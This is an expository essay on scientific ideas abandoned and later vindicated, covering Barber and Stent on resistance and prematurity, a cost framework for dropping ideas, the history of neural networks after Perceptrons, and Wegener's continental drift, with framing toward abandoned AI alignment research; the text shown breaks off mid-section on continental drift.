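# Scientific ideas dropped too early and later vindicated, and what they suggest about abandoned AI alignment research

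## What counts as dropping an idea too early

Scientists often drop ideas, and some of these later turn out to be right, at least in part. People then ask whether the field gave up too soon and whether anyone could have known. In the 1970s most AI researchers turned away from neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, but nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. For decades scientists dismissed continental drift, Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents have moved across the Earth's surface. Geophysical evidence later came to support the foundations of plate tectonics, as *The puzzle of scientific progress* recounts. Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as data come in, was out of favour for much of the twentieth century and is now a standard method. People ask the same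 questions about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers in that young field have already abandoned several lines of work, sometimes without anyone having shown that the idea was wrong.

### Abandonment and two kinds of mistake

Abandoning an idea can mean judging it false, ceasing to work on it, or ceasing to fund it, and any of these can happen without the others. A chemist may think a theory is probably true but set it aside because no instrument can test it yet. A funder may close a programme for lack of money while its staff still believe in the idea, and they may continue in the evenings if the work is cheap enough. Researchers even work on ideas they think are false when the methods are useful or the failures are instructive, which is why philosophers of science distinguish accepting an idea from pursuing it.

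A history of a field should count an idea as abandoned when most of the research community stops working on it, whether or not anyone has refuted it. Historians can count traces of work, such as papers and students, but belief mostly leaves none. Researchers may stop because they judge the idea false or because funding is cut, and a historian has to find out which of these causes, if either, applied in each case.

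A community can be wrong to abandon an idea in two ways. The decision is mistaken at the time if the evidence then available did not justify it, and in that case someone is at fault. For example, an engineering laboratory might give up on a new alloy because the test pieces crack, even though its staff had logged that the furnace was running 200 degrees too hot. A decision can also be reasonable at the time and mistaken only in hindsight, because later evidence showed it to be wrong. Nobody is at fault if doctors give up on a drug after three careful trials find no benefit, and thirty years later a newly invented genetic test identifies the one patient in fifty whom the drug cures.

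The laboratory should have read its logbook, but the doctors made the right decision given the evidence they had. So whether an idea later succeeds doesn't by itself settle whether people were justified in dropping it. If the alloy had turned out useless, the laboratory would still have dropped it for a bad reason and been right only by luck. Vindication, the later acceptance of a dropped idea because evidence or results came to support it, shows that dropping the idea was wrong in one of these ways. To find out which, a historian needs to know what people knew and when.

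### Barber on resistance by scientists

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in *Science*. In the subtitle, he pointed out that resistance by scientists had yet to receive the scrutiny given to resistance from churches and ideologies (quoted in Lederberg 2004, *resistance to scientific discovery*). The historian I. B. Cohen, reviewing Barber's collected studies, thought the subject had been neglected because many people imagine that scientists welcome every new idea (in Garfield 1992, *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*).

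According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), Barber, who worked from examples, attributed resistance to the clash between a new idea and prevailing science, to professional specialisation, and to the discoverer's standing in the social system of science. Some of these justify resistance better than others. A clash with prevailing science can be a good reason for doubt, because all the evidence for a well-tested theory counts against a claim that contradicts it. A discoverer's low standing is at best weak evidence about the discovery. Specialisation falls between the two, because specialists who ignore work outside their training may be lazy, or may rightly think themselves unqualified to judge it.

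"Resistance" therefore describes how scientists behaved and leaves open whether they behaved badly. Some evidence also suggests that the social causes are not the main ones. Mir and Ausloos cite a 1970 citation study by the sociologist Stephen Cole, which found that a paper's quality determines its reception, although the author's earlier reputation also has an effect.

### Stent on premature discoveries

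In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge. He wanted a test that didn't depend on whether the discovery had been neglected. People often call neglected discoveries "ahead of their time", and Stent worried that the phrase was empty, because if neglect is the only sign that a discovery came too early, its coming too early cannot explain the neglect.

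His main case was the discovery that genes are made of DNA. In 1944 the bacteriologist Oswald Avery and two colleagues worked with two strains of the bacterium that causes pneumonia. One has a smooth capsule that protects it from the body's defences, and the other is a mutant that has lost the ability to make the capsule. When they added an extract of the capsuled strain to the mutant bacteria, some of the mutants regained the capsule. Avery purified the active substance in the extract and identified it as DNA.

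Geneticists knew of this result and discussed it, but they did not build on it. Stent checked the proceedings of a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics. Only one of the twenty essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery's work, and that was a colleague of Avery's who doubted that the active substance was pure DNA.

According to Stent, the obstacle was that chemists then thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, rather like starch, in which the same four units repeat in a fixed order. A molecule that is always the same cannot carry different hereditary messages, so proteins, which vary enormously, looked like the better candidate. By 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the four units do not occur in equal amounts and that their proportions differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at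 least 80 per cent of the viral DNA enters the cell and at least 80 per cent of the viral protein stays outside. This time biologists responded immediately, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

Stent rejected the explanation that Avery was too modest to promote his work, and the wide discussion of the 1944 paper supports him. The biologist H. V. Wyatt raised a stronger objection in 1975, reported by Mir and Ausloos, that the reasons for the delay in Avery's case were purely technical. Stent's second example is also questionable. He held that Gregor Mendel's discovery of the gene in 1865 waited 35 years for recognition because nothing in the anatomy or physiology of the day corresponded to discrete hereditary units, and because biologists were not used to statistics. But in 1970 Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, disputed the story that Mendel's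 work had gone unacknowledged. Neither case is strictly an abandonment, because other scientists had never taken up the idea. The cases are still relevant because scientists need the same kind of reason to ignore an idea as to drop it.

A premature claim in Stent's sense need not be true. Around 1960 some psychologists reported that they could transfer a memory by injecting an untrained animal with an extract from the tissues of a trained one. Others had difficulty repeating the experiments, and few neurophysiologists tried to check them. Stent called the theory premature "whether true or false", because no chain of reasonable inferences led from what was known about the brain to memories stored in single molecules. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) takes the opposite view, that prematurity can be recognised only in retrospect. The disagreement is partly about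 definition, because the paper reserves the term for real discoveries that scientists neglected or resisted, and nobody can identify those until they have proved sound. Stent's test can be applied in the present because it doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so it cannot pick out the neglected ideas that are worth rescuing.

Stent also thought scientists were right to ignore premature claims. Hook's explanation, in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002), a volume of replies to Stent, is that a community that took up every such claim would be overwhelmed by false leads. Stent took a second reason from his Berkeley colleague C. West Churchman's discussion of extrasensory perception. Without a hypothesis about how a phenomenon could work, an experimenter cannot tell whether it is the only possible explanation for a set of observations, and more data of the same kind will not help.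 The historians, scientists and philosophers in Hook's volume did not agree on any of this.

### Premature ideas and premature decisions

Stent called an idea premature if it lacked a connection to what its field accepted at the time. This differs from premature abandonment, which is a decision to drop an idea too early, and either can occur without the other.

Stent retells the story of the physical chemist Michael Polanyi's theory of adsorption, a premature idea that other scientists had some reason to reject. Adsorption is the sticking of gas molecules to a solid surface. Between 1914 and 1916, Polanyi proposed that the force on a gas molecule depends only on where the molecule is, not on the other molecules nearby. He had strong experimental evidence. But physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in the structure of matter, and if adsorption was electrical too, the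 molecules would affect one another, contrary to his theory. Leading authorities found the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed he would have lost his career if he had kept defending it without publishing more acceptable work.

Half a century later, Polanyi nevertheless held that this miscarriage of scientific method "could not have been avoided". He argued that scientists need a shared view of nature to work together, and must presume that evidence against that view is invalid, in the hope that the evidence will prove false or irrelevant. If he was right, the rejection was a mistake only in hindsight. I think that is generous to his critics, who had his experimental results available, and a field that applied his presumption without limit could excuse many mistaken rejections.

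In the 1930s a new quantum-mechanical theory of the forces between molecules removed the main objection to Polanyi's theory, but nobody rediscovered his theory until the 1950s. That delay is harder to excuse than the original rejection. The original judgement had been so authoritative that people did not check whether the reasons for it still held. A decision to drop an idea can be reasonable at first and gradually become mistaken, given what is known by then, without anyone making a new decision.

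Bacterial sex is an example of the reverse, a discovery that scientists could have made and understood earlier with the methods they had. Zuckerman and Lederberg call such discoveries postmature. In 1946 Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria can exchange genes, within about two months of Lederberg joining Tatum's laboratory at Yale. The experiment had been feasible in principle since 1908. But since the 1870s bacteriologists had classed bacteria as "fission fungi", organisms that reproduce only by splitting, and they attributed reports of variation to contaminated cultures. Geneticists preferred larger organisms, in which they could easily see the results of a cross.

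Lederberg was assessing the delay of his own discovery, which is a reason for some caution. Still, his case shows how a negative result can be misleading. With the techniques of 1946, only about five per cent of strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* show gene exchange, so someone who had tried the experiment earlier on a single strain would probably have seen nothing and might have given up as a result.

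### The costs of keeping and dropping

In this section, an idea is good if further work would bear out at least an important part of it. A field has to judge its ideas without hindsight, so it can make two errors, dropping a good idea or keeping a bad one.

| | The field keeps working on it | The field drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good idea** | No error. The field pays the ordinary cost of research and gets the results. | Error. Results come late or never, and people who know the methods leave. |
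| **Bad idea** | Error. Money, careers and attention go to a dead end while better ideas wait. | No error. The field loses what it has already spent and frees its people for other work. |

Stories about vindicated ideas concern only one of the two errors, the loss of a good idea. The other error, keeping a bad idea, can waste salaries and also lead a field to neglect a good one. For example, neuroscientists have long discussed "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to a single person or object, such as one's grandmother. *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that the reasoning behind them sidelined fruitful lines of inquiry already present in the 1970s.

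How willing a field should be to drop an idea depends on *L*, the loss from dropping it if it is good, and *W*, the waste from keeping it if it is bad. If *p* is the probability that the idea is good, the expected loss is *pL* from dropping it and (1 − *p*)*W* from keeping it. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *W*/(*L* + *W*). This threshold is one half if *L* and *W* are equal, and one in ten if *L* is nine times *W*.

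The same calculation shows what Stent's critics have to deny. If only one in 500 unconnected claims is sound, checking them all is worthwhile only when a sound one is worth about 500 times the effort of a check. Some discoveries are worth that much, as the one about DNA surely was. But the calculation assumes that a field must either keep an idea or drop it, when it could also leave two people on the idea and move the other fifty to other work.

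Everything then depends on *p*, and the obvious way to estimate it is from the record of similar ideas. A base rate is the share of cases in a group, called the reference class, that have some outcome. Suppose a drug company has shelved 200 compounds and ten of them later reached patients, a base rate of 5 per cent. Suppose also that the company shelved 150 of the compounds because they were toxic and the other 50 to save money, and that one of the toxic compounds and nine of the others later reached patients. The base rate is then below 1 per cent for the toxic group and 18 per cent for the money-saving group. Each figure is correct for its own reference class, so the estimate of *p* depends heavily on the choice of class.

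A list of successes can't show how likely resisted work is to be excellent, because that would also require a count of the resisted work that came to nothing. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) describes cases in which 19 future Nobel laureates met resistance to their discoveries from the scientific community, and cases in which 24 met resistance from journal editors or referees. These cases show that even excellent work can meet resistance.

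Even the choice of reference class is open to dispute for an alignment agenda, meaning a line of research intended to make AI systems do what people intend. An agenda usually combines a claim about how AI systems behave, a method for changing that behaviour, and a guess about what future systems will be like, and the guess can be wrong even if the method is sound. Someone estimating the chance that an abandoned agenda will return could compare it with scientific theories that researchers took to be false, engineering methods that lost out to something cheaper, or projects that ran out of money. There is no reason to expect ideas in these groups to return at the same rate.

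## Neural networks after Perceptrons

During the 1960s most American AI researchers stopped trying to build learning machines from neural networks and turned to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Popular accounts often blame one book, *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favoured the symbolic approach. The book proves that a simple kind of network cannot recognise certain patterns. Whether the field was wrong to drop neural networks depends on how broadly those proofs apply and on what the research groups had already tried.

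### How a perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented the perceptron to the press in 1958 with support from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). The unit that makes the decision multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ, the output is

1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

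A unit with two inputs of 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes "and", because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1.

The perceptron learns its weights from labelled examples. If its output is correct, the weights and threshold stay the same. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the learning rule adds each input to its own weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If the output is 1 and should be 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1. The weight of an input that is 0 doesn't change, because that input didn't contribute to the error.

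The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights and threshold classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of mistakes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits the simple proof to Novikoff. The proof treats the threshold as one more weight, attached to an input that is always −1, and starts with all the weights at zero. Suppose that no example, written as a vector, is longer than R, and that some ideal weight vector of length 1 puts every example on the correct side with a margin of at least γ. Each correction raises the dot product of the current and ideal weights by at least γ, so after M mistakes the dot product is at least Mγ. Each correction also adds at most R² to the squared length of the current weights, so after M mistakes their length is at most R√M. The dot product cannot exceed this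 length, so Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

The theorem is no help if no correct setting exists. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

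A network can compute XOR if it has one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit computes "and" and sends the result to the output with a weight of −2, while the two inputs also feed the output directly with weights of 1. The totals for the four cases are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, so an output threshold of 0.5 gives XOR. Specialists knew this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, which Olazaran quotes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to teach the intermediate layers.

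Rosenblatt knew the limits of his machine too. The Mark 1 perceptron had 400 inputs in a square grid, 512 intermediate units and eight outputs, but only the connections to the outputs changed during training. It treated two figures as similar if they covered much the same part of the grid, so what it learned about a square on the left did not carry over to a square on the right. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently. The newspapers had been less careful, with *The New York Times* reporting in 1958 that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

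### What Minsky and Papert proved

A network with one hidden unit can compute XOR, so that example was never a strong argument against neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert's main results concern perceptrons like Rosenblatt's, in which fixed first-layer units each combine several points of a picture. They asked how many points a unit must depend on, and their 1967 paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, defined the *order* of a pattern as the smallest number k for which a perceptron can recognise it using units that each depend on at most k points.

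XOR has order 2, because a unit that depends on both inputs can compute their product, and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is positive only when exactly one input is 1. Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is not convex if the midpoint between two of its points lies outside it, and a unit can check for this by looking at those three points. Small units are therefore enough to detect some properties of a whole figure, however large the picture is.

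A perceptron whose units each depend on only a few points of a picture cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points leaves the answers unchanged. The weighted sum of the units' outputs then becomes a polynomial in the number of black points, and its degree is at most the largest number of points on which any unit depends. In a picture of N points, this polynomial must cross the threshold N times as the count rises from 0 to N, so its degree must be at least N. At least one unit must therefore depend on every point in the picture, which defeats the design's purpose of reaching a decision by combining many small pieces of evidence.

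The 1969 book gives a short argument that a perceptron whose units each cover a small area cannot detect connectedness, the property of being all in one piece. A figure in two pieces can be much longer than any unit's area and drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. To classify the joined figures correctly, the perceptron needs each change alone to raise its total above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so the two changes together raise the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron wrongly classes the result as connected. A longer proof shows that the order of connectedness grows without limit as the picture grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron would need units that each depend on many hundreds of points.

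Minsky and Papert also thought the convergence theorem guaranteed little of practical value. A machine with a finite number of settings can eventually find the right one by trying them all, so the important question is how long learning takes. For some tasks they described, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. For others, the weights differ so much in size that a simple analogue device could not store them once the picture has more than about 20 points.

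David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of the brain but a weak one for engineering, because Minsky and Papert had shown that an ordinary serial program can test connectedness with very little memory. Block also complained that they had treated the single-layer perceptron as the final structure, when its supporters saw it as "a temporary handhold".

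Block was right here, because Minsky and Papert proved nothing general against networks that learn in more than one layer. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Their 1967 paper discusses one two-layer design, the Gamba machine, in which every first-layer unit weighs all the points of the picture. It computes parity easily, but they held that it would need exponentially many units for connectedness. That limit applies to one design on one task, and leaves open whether anyone could find a learning rule for networks with several layers.

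In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky still called it a "false rumor" that better training had overcome the old limits. The theorems still hold for the machines they describe, and a network without loops may need to be very large for some tasks. But a layered network with enough units can compute any logical function of pictures of a fixed size, as Hawkins had written fifty years before the interview.

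### Why the groups stopped

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff developed a unit much like Rosenblatt's, with a learning rule called LMS that reduces the average squared error. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for training two layers that worked in small experiments, but his group never found a general rule as reliable as LMS. In a 1989 interview, Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and gave this as the main reason for leaving the field. LMS did very well elsewhere. Widrow's group used it in antennas that suppress jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

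Widrow dated this loss of enthusiasm to about 1965 or 1966, when he remembered Hoff leaving for Intel. Intel was founded in 1968, so at least part of this recollection is wrong. But Widrow's group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, which fits a change of direction before *Perceptrons* appeared.

Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built a network machine, Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, analysed the limits of such machines in a 1965 book and reported that no efficient procedure existed for training both of their layers together. The group's funding was also running out, and its members admired new work at MIT on programs that turned photographs into line drawings and compared these with stored shapes. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Peter Hart,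 who joined in 1966, recalled that the group's outlook was largely symbolic by then. The group later built a mobile robot, Shakey, with money from ARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

Rosenblatt kept working until he died in a boating accident in 1971. His last perceptron project, Tobermory, was meant to see, hear and speak. He also looked for ways to detect planets around other stars and tried to transfer memories between rats. Stent later called the memory-transfer work premature.

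Rosenblatt had trouble finding money for large machines. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR at the time, recalled that the office had about $40,000 or $50,000 to give, whereas ARPA could fund projects with hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out, and thought this was because he did not offer a large practical benefit. In a 1971 tribute, however, a Cornell colleague recalled that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment, a clause in the 1970 military budget that limited research money to work of direct military relevance. Olazaran could not establish when the support ended. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the first perceptron at ONR, doubted that more money would have helped, and thought a large machine "would have been pointless".

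Two of the three groups had stopped before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book cannot have caused their departure. Its arguments may have contributed, because Minsky had been making them since the late 1950s, in public debates with Rosenblatt and in a well-known 1961 paper. The book probably did more to keep newcomers out. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts that when a new edition appeared in 1988, Minsky and Papert argued that the work had already slowed before the first edition for lack of new results. The dates mostly support their account.

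Olazaran holds that scientific controversies end when one side gathers more allies and resources, and that technical superiority cannot explain the outcome. He concludes that the step from theorems about one layer to the rejection of all neural networks was social. The theorems certainly did not imply that rejection. But the people he interviewed described a technical obstacle that all three groups had met before the book existed. They were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Neural networks had since come back into fashion, so former researchers had reason to justify leaving. Hawkins's review and Nilsson's book are better evidence because both recorded the obstacle at the time.

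### Those who continued

Some researchers kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, often as a branch of brain science or psychology. Europe and Japan had a larger share of the work than before. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen studied networks that store associations. In the United States, Stephen Grossberg developed networks that learn without a teacher, and later complained of Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" during his years at MIT. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, published in 1980. This layered network could recognise a character after it had moved across the grid, which Rosenblatt's machine had failed to do.

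Two other researchers worked directly on training hidden layers. Shun-ichi Amari, also in Japan, described in 1967 how to adjust a layered network by repeatedly reducing its error. Paul Werbos described the method now called backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, says Werbos has the best claim to inventing it. American AI therefore came closest to abandoning neural networks completely, but even there, researchers did not abandon the learning rule that Widrow's group had taken into engineering.

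### Training a hidden unit

Correcting a hidden unit requires working out how much it contributed to a mistake. This is difficult with Rosenblatt's units because their output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on the answer, so it doesn't show whether the weight should go up or down. Backpropagation replaces the jump with a smooth curve, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted total minus the threshold. Each weight then has a measurable effect on the error, and the chain rule of calculus gives the size of that effect.

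In this example, an XOR network with one hidden unit has imperfect starting values. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −1 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5. Both inputs are 1, so the correct output is 0.

1. Run the network forwards. For the hidden unit, z = 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and its output is s(0.5) = 0.62. For the output unit, z = 1 + 1 − 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.88, and its answer is s(0.88) = 0.71, which is much too high.
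2. Find the error signal at the output. If the error is half the squared difference between the answer and the target, its rate of change with the output unit's z is the difference times the slope of the curve, or 0.71 × (0.71 × 0.29) ≈ 0.15.
3. Pass the signal back to the hidden unit. Multiply it by the connecting weight, −1, and by the slope of the hidden unit's curve, 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24. The result is about −0.034, and the minus sign means that a more active hidden unit would reduce the error.
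4. Correct the weights. From each weight, subtract the signal of the unit it feeds times the value it carries. The direct weights fall from 1 to 0.85, the weight from the hidden unit goes from −1 to −1.09, and the hidden unit's own weights rise from 1 to 1.03. The thresholds move the other way, to 0.65 for the output unit and 1.47 for the hidden unit.

The same inputs now produce 0.59 instead of 0.71. The hidden unit has become slightly more active when both inputs are 1, and its effect on the output has become more negative, although nobody specified what it should do. Repeating the process many times over all four cases can bring the outputs close to 0, 1, 1 and 0.

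Backpropagation required no new mathematics. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, call it a simple application of the ancient chain rule, and note that the community took decades to realise its relevance. Liu attributes the delay partly to bad luck and partly to researchers' assumptions. They pictured neurons as firing in an all-or-nothing way, wanted networks to carry out exact logic, and feared that a method of gradual improvement would get stuck at a poor minimum. In 1996 Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Egbert Boers proved that the error of the smallest XOR network has no poor minimum, but there is no such general guarantee for larger networks. The early groups had wanted a rule for several layers as dependable as the single-layer rule. Backpropagation does not meet that standard, but it became popular because it worked in experiments.

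### The revival, a second lull and ImageNet

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a small meeting in California for researchers who were working on similar ideas with little contact. Two years later the Parallel Distributed Processing group formed at the University of California, San Diego. In 1986 three of its members, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, described backpropagation in *Nature*, and the group published two influential volumes on neural networks. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had trained a network to read handwritten digits from US mail with an error rate of about 5 per cent.

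Neural networks then struggled again in the late 1990s and early 2000s. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) attributes this to a shortage of data, difficulty with optimisation and, above all, a lack of computing power. It dates the recovery to about 2006, by which time Canadian funding was helping some of the researchers who had stayed in the field.

The result that convinced most others came in 2012, in a competition to label photographs from the ImageNet collection using 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million adjustable weights. They had trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for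 the runner-up, which used other methods.

### Whether the computers were too slow

If 1970s computers could not have trained a useful network, abandoning neural networks then did little harm. Sara Hooker argues in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are a prominent example, because training them consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, which graphics cards do faster than conventional processors by working in parallel.

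A computer engineer commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* applies the argument to the 1970s. A small serial program reuses the same few instructions, but a network normally has to fetch every weight each time it produces an output. Special circuits for networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon. However, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog point out that special hardware was the more efficient way to run a network in Rosenblatt's time, so ordinary computers gained the advantage only later.

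Rough estimates of training computation help separate small networks from large ones. LeCun's digit reader had 64,660 connections and was shown 167,693 examples during training, counting repeats. At about six arithmetic operations per connection per example, its training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. Another commenter in the same discussion puts the figure for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, at 2 × 10¹³. The 2012 ImageNet network needed roughly 5 × 10¹⁷.

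| Network | CDC 6600 (1964), about 1 million operations per second | Cray-1 (1976), 160 million per second at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, 1989 | 18 hours | 7 minutes |
| TD-Gammon, early 1990s | 8 months | 35 hours |
| ImageNet network, 2012 | 16,000 years | 100 years |

Actual running times would have been several times longer. LeCun's network took three days to train on a workstation roughly as fast as the CDC 6600. The fastest computers of the late 1960s could still have trained a digit reader in days or weeks. Training the ImageNet network would have been impossible, because its weights alone needed about thirty times the Cray-1's memory and nobody had a million labelled digital photographs.

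Getting time on such a computer would have been hard, because each cost millions of dollars and, according to Olazaran, symbolic AI researchers at ARPA-funded centres had monopolised access to computers. The engineer also doubted that small networks would have been much use, beyond saving the post office a little money. Hardware can therefore explain why the large successes came so late, and why a funder in 1970 might have expected little from small networks. But it can't explain why nobody in the main American groups trained a hidden layer by backpropagation, since a network as small as the XOR one needs hardly any computing power.

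### Whether the decision was mistaken at the time

Widrow and the SRI researchers had good reasons to stop. They had worked on the training problem for years without finding a general solution, and they moved to projects that succeeded. ONR was also right to doubt the value of a larger perceptron, because a larger machine would still have lacked a way to train hidden layers.

The wider field was wrong, even given what it knew then, to treat the question of whether multilayer networks could be trained as settled. Researchers knew that networks with hidden units could compute functions that single-layer perceptrons could not, and Minsky and Papert had no general proof that such networks could not be trained. *Perceptrons* itself described this as an open research problem. Work on a learning rule needed only a few salaries and very little computing, so the field could have moved most of its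 people and money to symbolic AI and still kept studying the problem.

More work on neural networks might not have brought quick success. Amari found a way to train hidden layers in 1967, and Werbos found one in 1974, but most of the field took no notice until 1986. With more attention to these methods, researchers might have built working digit readers ten or fifteen years sooner. The neglect probably delayed large networks much less, because they also required graphics cards and large datasets that only became available later.

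## Continental drift before plate tectonics

Critics of continental drift had better reasons than critics of neural networks. Minsky and Papert had no general proof against networks with several layers, but in the 1920s the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Alfred Wegener had proposed could not move a continent. Wegener also dated the opening of the North Atlantic far too late and greatly overestimated how fast Greenland was moving. But he was right that continents move, and most geologists came to accept this in the late 1960s, more than fifty years after he first proposed it.

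### Wegener's case

In 1910 Wegener, a German meteorologist, noticed on a map that the coasts of Africa and South America match, but he thought nothing could have moved them apart. The next year he came across fossil evidence for a former land connection between Brazil and Africa, and in January 1912 he presented his theory in Frankfurt. His book *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* appeared in German in 1915 and in English in 1924.

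*Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011) reprints the opening chapter of the English edition of Wegener's book. The chapter starts with the coastlines of South America and Africa. The bend in the Brazilian coast at Cape San Roque fits the angle of the African coast near Cameroon, and further south every projection on one side matches a bay on the other. Wegener took the true edge of a continent to be the steep slope down to the deep sea floor rather than the shoreline.

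Matching outlines could be a coincidence, so Wegener looked for features that continued from one continent to another. A belt of folded mountains reaches the sea in South Africa and resumes south of Buenos Aires, and ancient rocks in Brazil match rocks in West Africa. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print continue across the tear, as O'Hara (2018) recounts in *Continental Drift*. Fossils of the plant *Glossopteris* occur in South America, Africa, India and Australia.

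Wegener's best evidence came from past climates. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left debris and scratched rock in all four of those places. If the continents had been where they are now, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached India, north of the equator. In Wegener's reconstruction, the glaciated areas form a single region around the South Pole.

Geologists already explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener objected on the basis of isostasy, the principle that continents float on denser material beneath them. He took a continental block to be about 100 kilometres thick and to stand about 5 kilometres above that material. A floating block displaces its own weight, so, ignoring the sea water, the block must weigh as much as 95 kilometres of the denser material. If something pushed the block down to the level of the ocean floor,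 it would displace another 5 kilometres of that material and would rise again once the pushing stopped.

In a 1911 letter quoted in Scientific American's *January 6, 1912*, Wegener told the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, his future father-in-law, that the connection between South America and Africa must have either sunk or split apart. Isostasy was a strong argument against whole continents sinking, although it left open whether narrow land bridges might have formed and disappeared.

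Geologists also needed a new theory of mountains. Many had thought that the Earth's surface wrinkled as the planet cooled and shrank. *Continental Drift*, by the historian Naomi Oreskes, lists three discoveries that undermined this view. The folded rocks of the Alps and Appalachians implied an impossible amount of shrinkage, isostasy meant that continents and ocean floors could not change places, and radioactive elements were heating the Earth from within. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building" (quoted in Oreskes, 2011, *Plate tectonics*).

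### What the critics got right

Wegener thought that the tidal pull of the sun and moon dragged continents westwards, and that a small force caused by the Earth's equatorial bulge pulled them towards the equator. Holmes, in *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, reported Jeffreys's calculations and accepted them, although he supported drift. The tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to have the effects claimed for it, and would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. The force towards the equator is at most 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, about the pressure under five centimetres of water. A mountain range 5 kilometres high exerts more than 200,000 times that pressure on its base.

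The theory also required the ocean floor to be weak enough to let a continent through but strong enough to fold it. Wegener held that the Americas had moved westwards through the floor and that its resistance had crumpled their leading edges into mountains. He answered that rock may behave like sealing wax, which breaks under a blow but flows under a steady load. O'Hara points out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the same slow movement would have to make the floor flow and the continent crumple. Jeffreys added that if the ocean floor were so fluid, its hills and valleys would have flattened out long ago.

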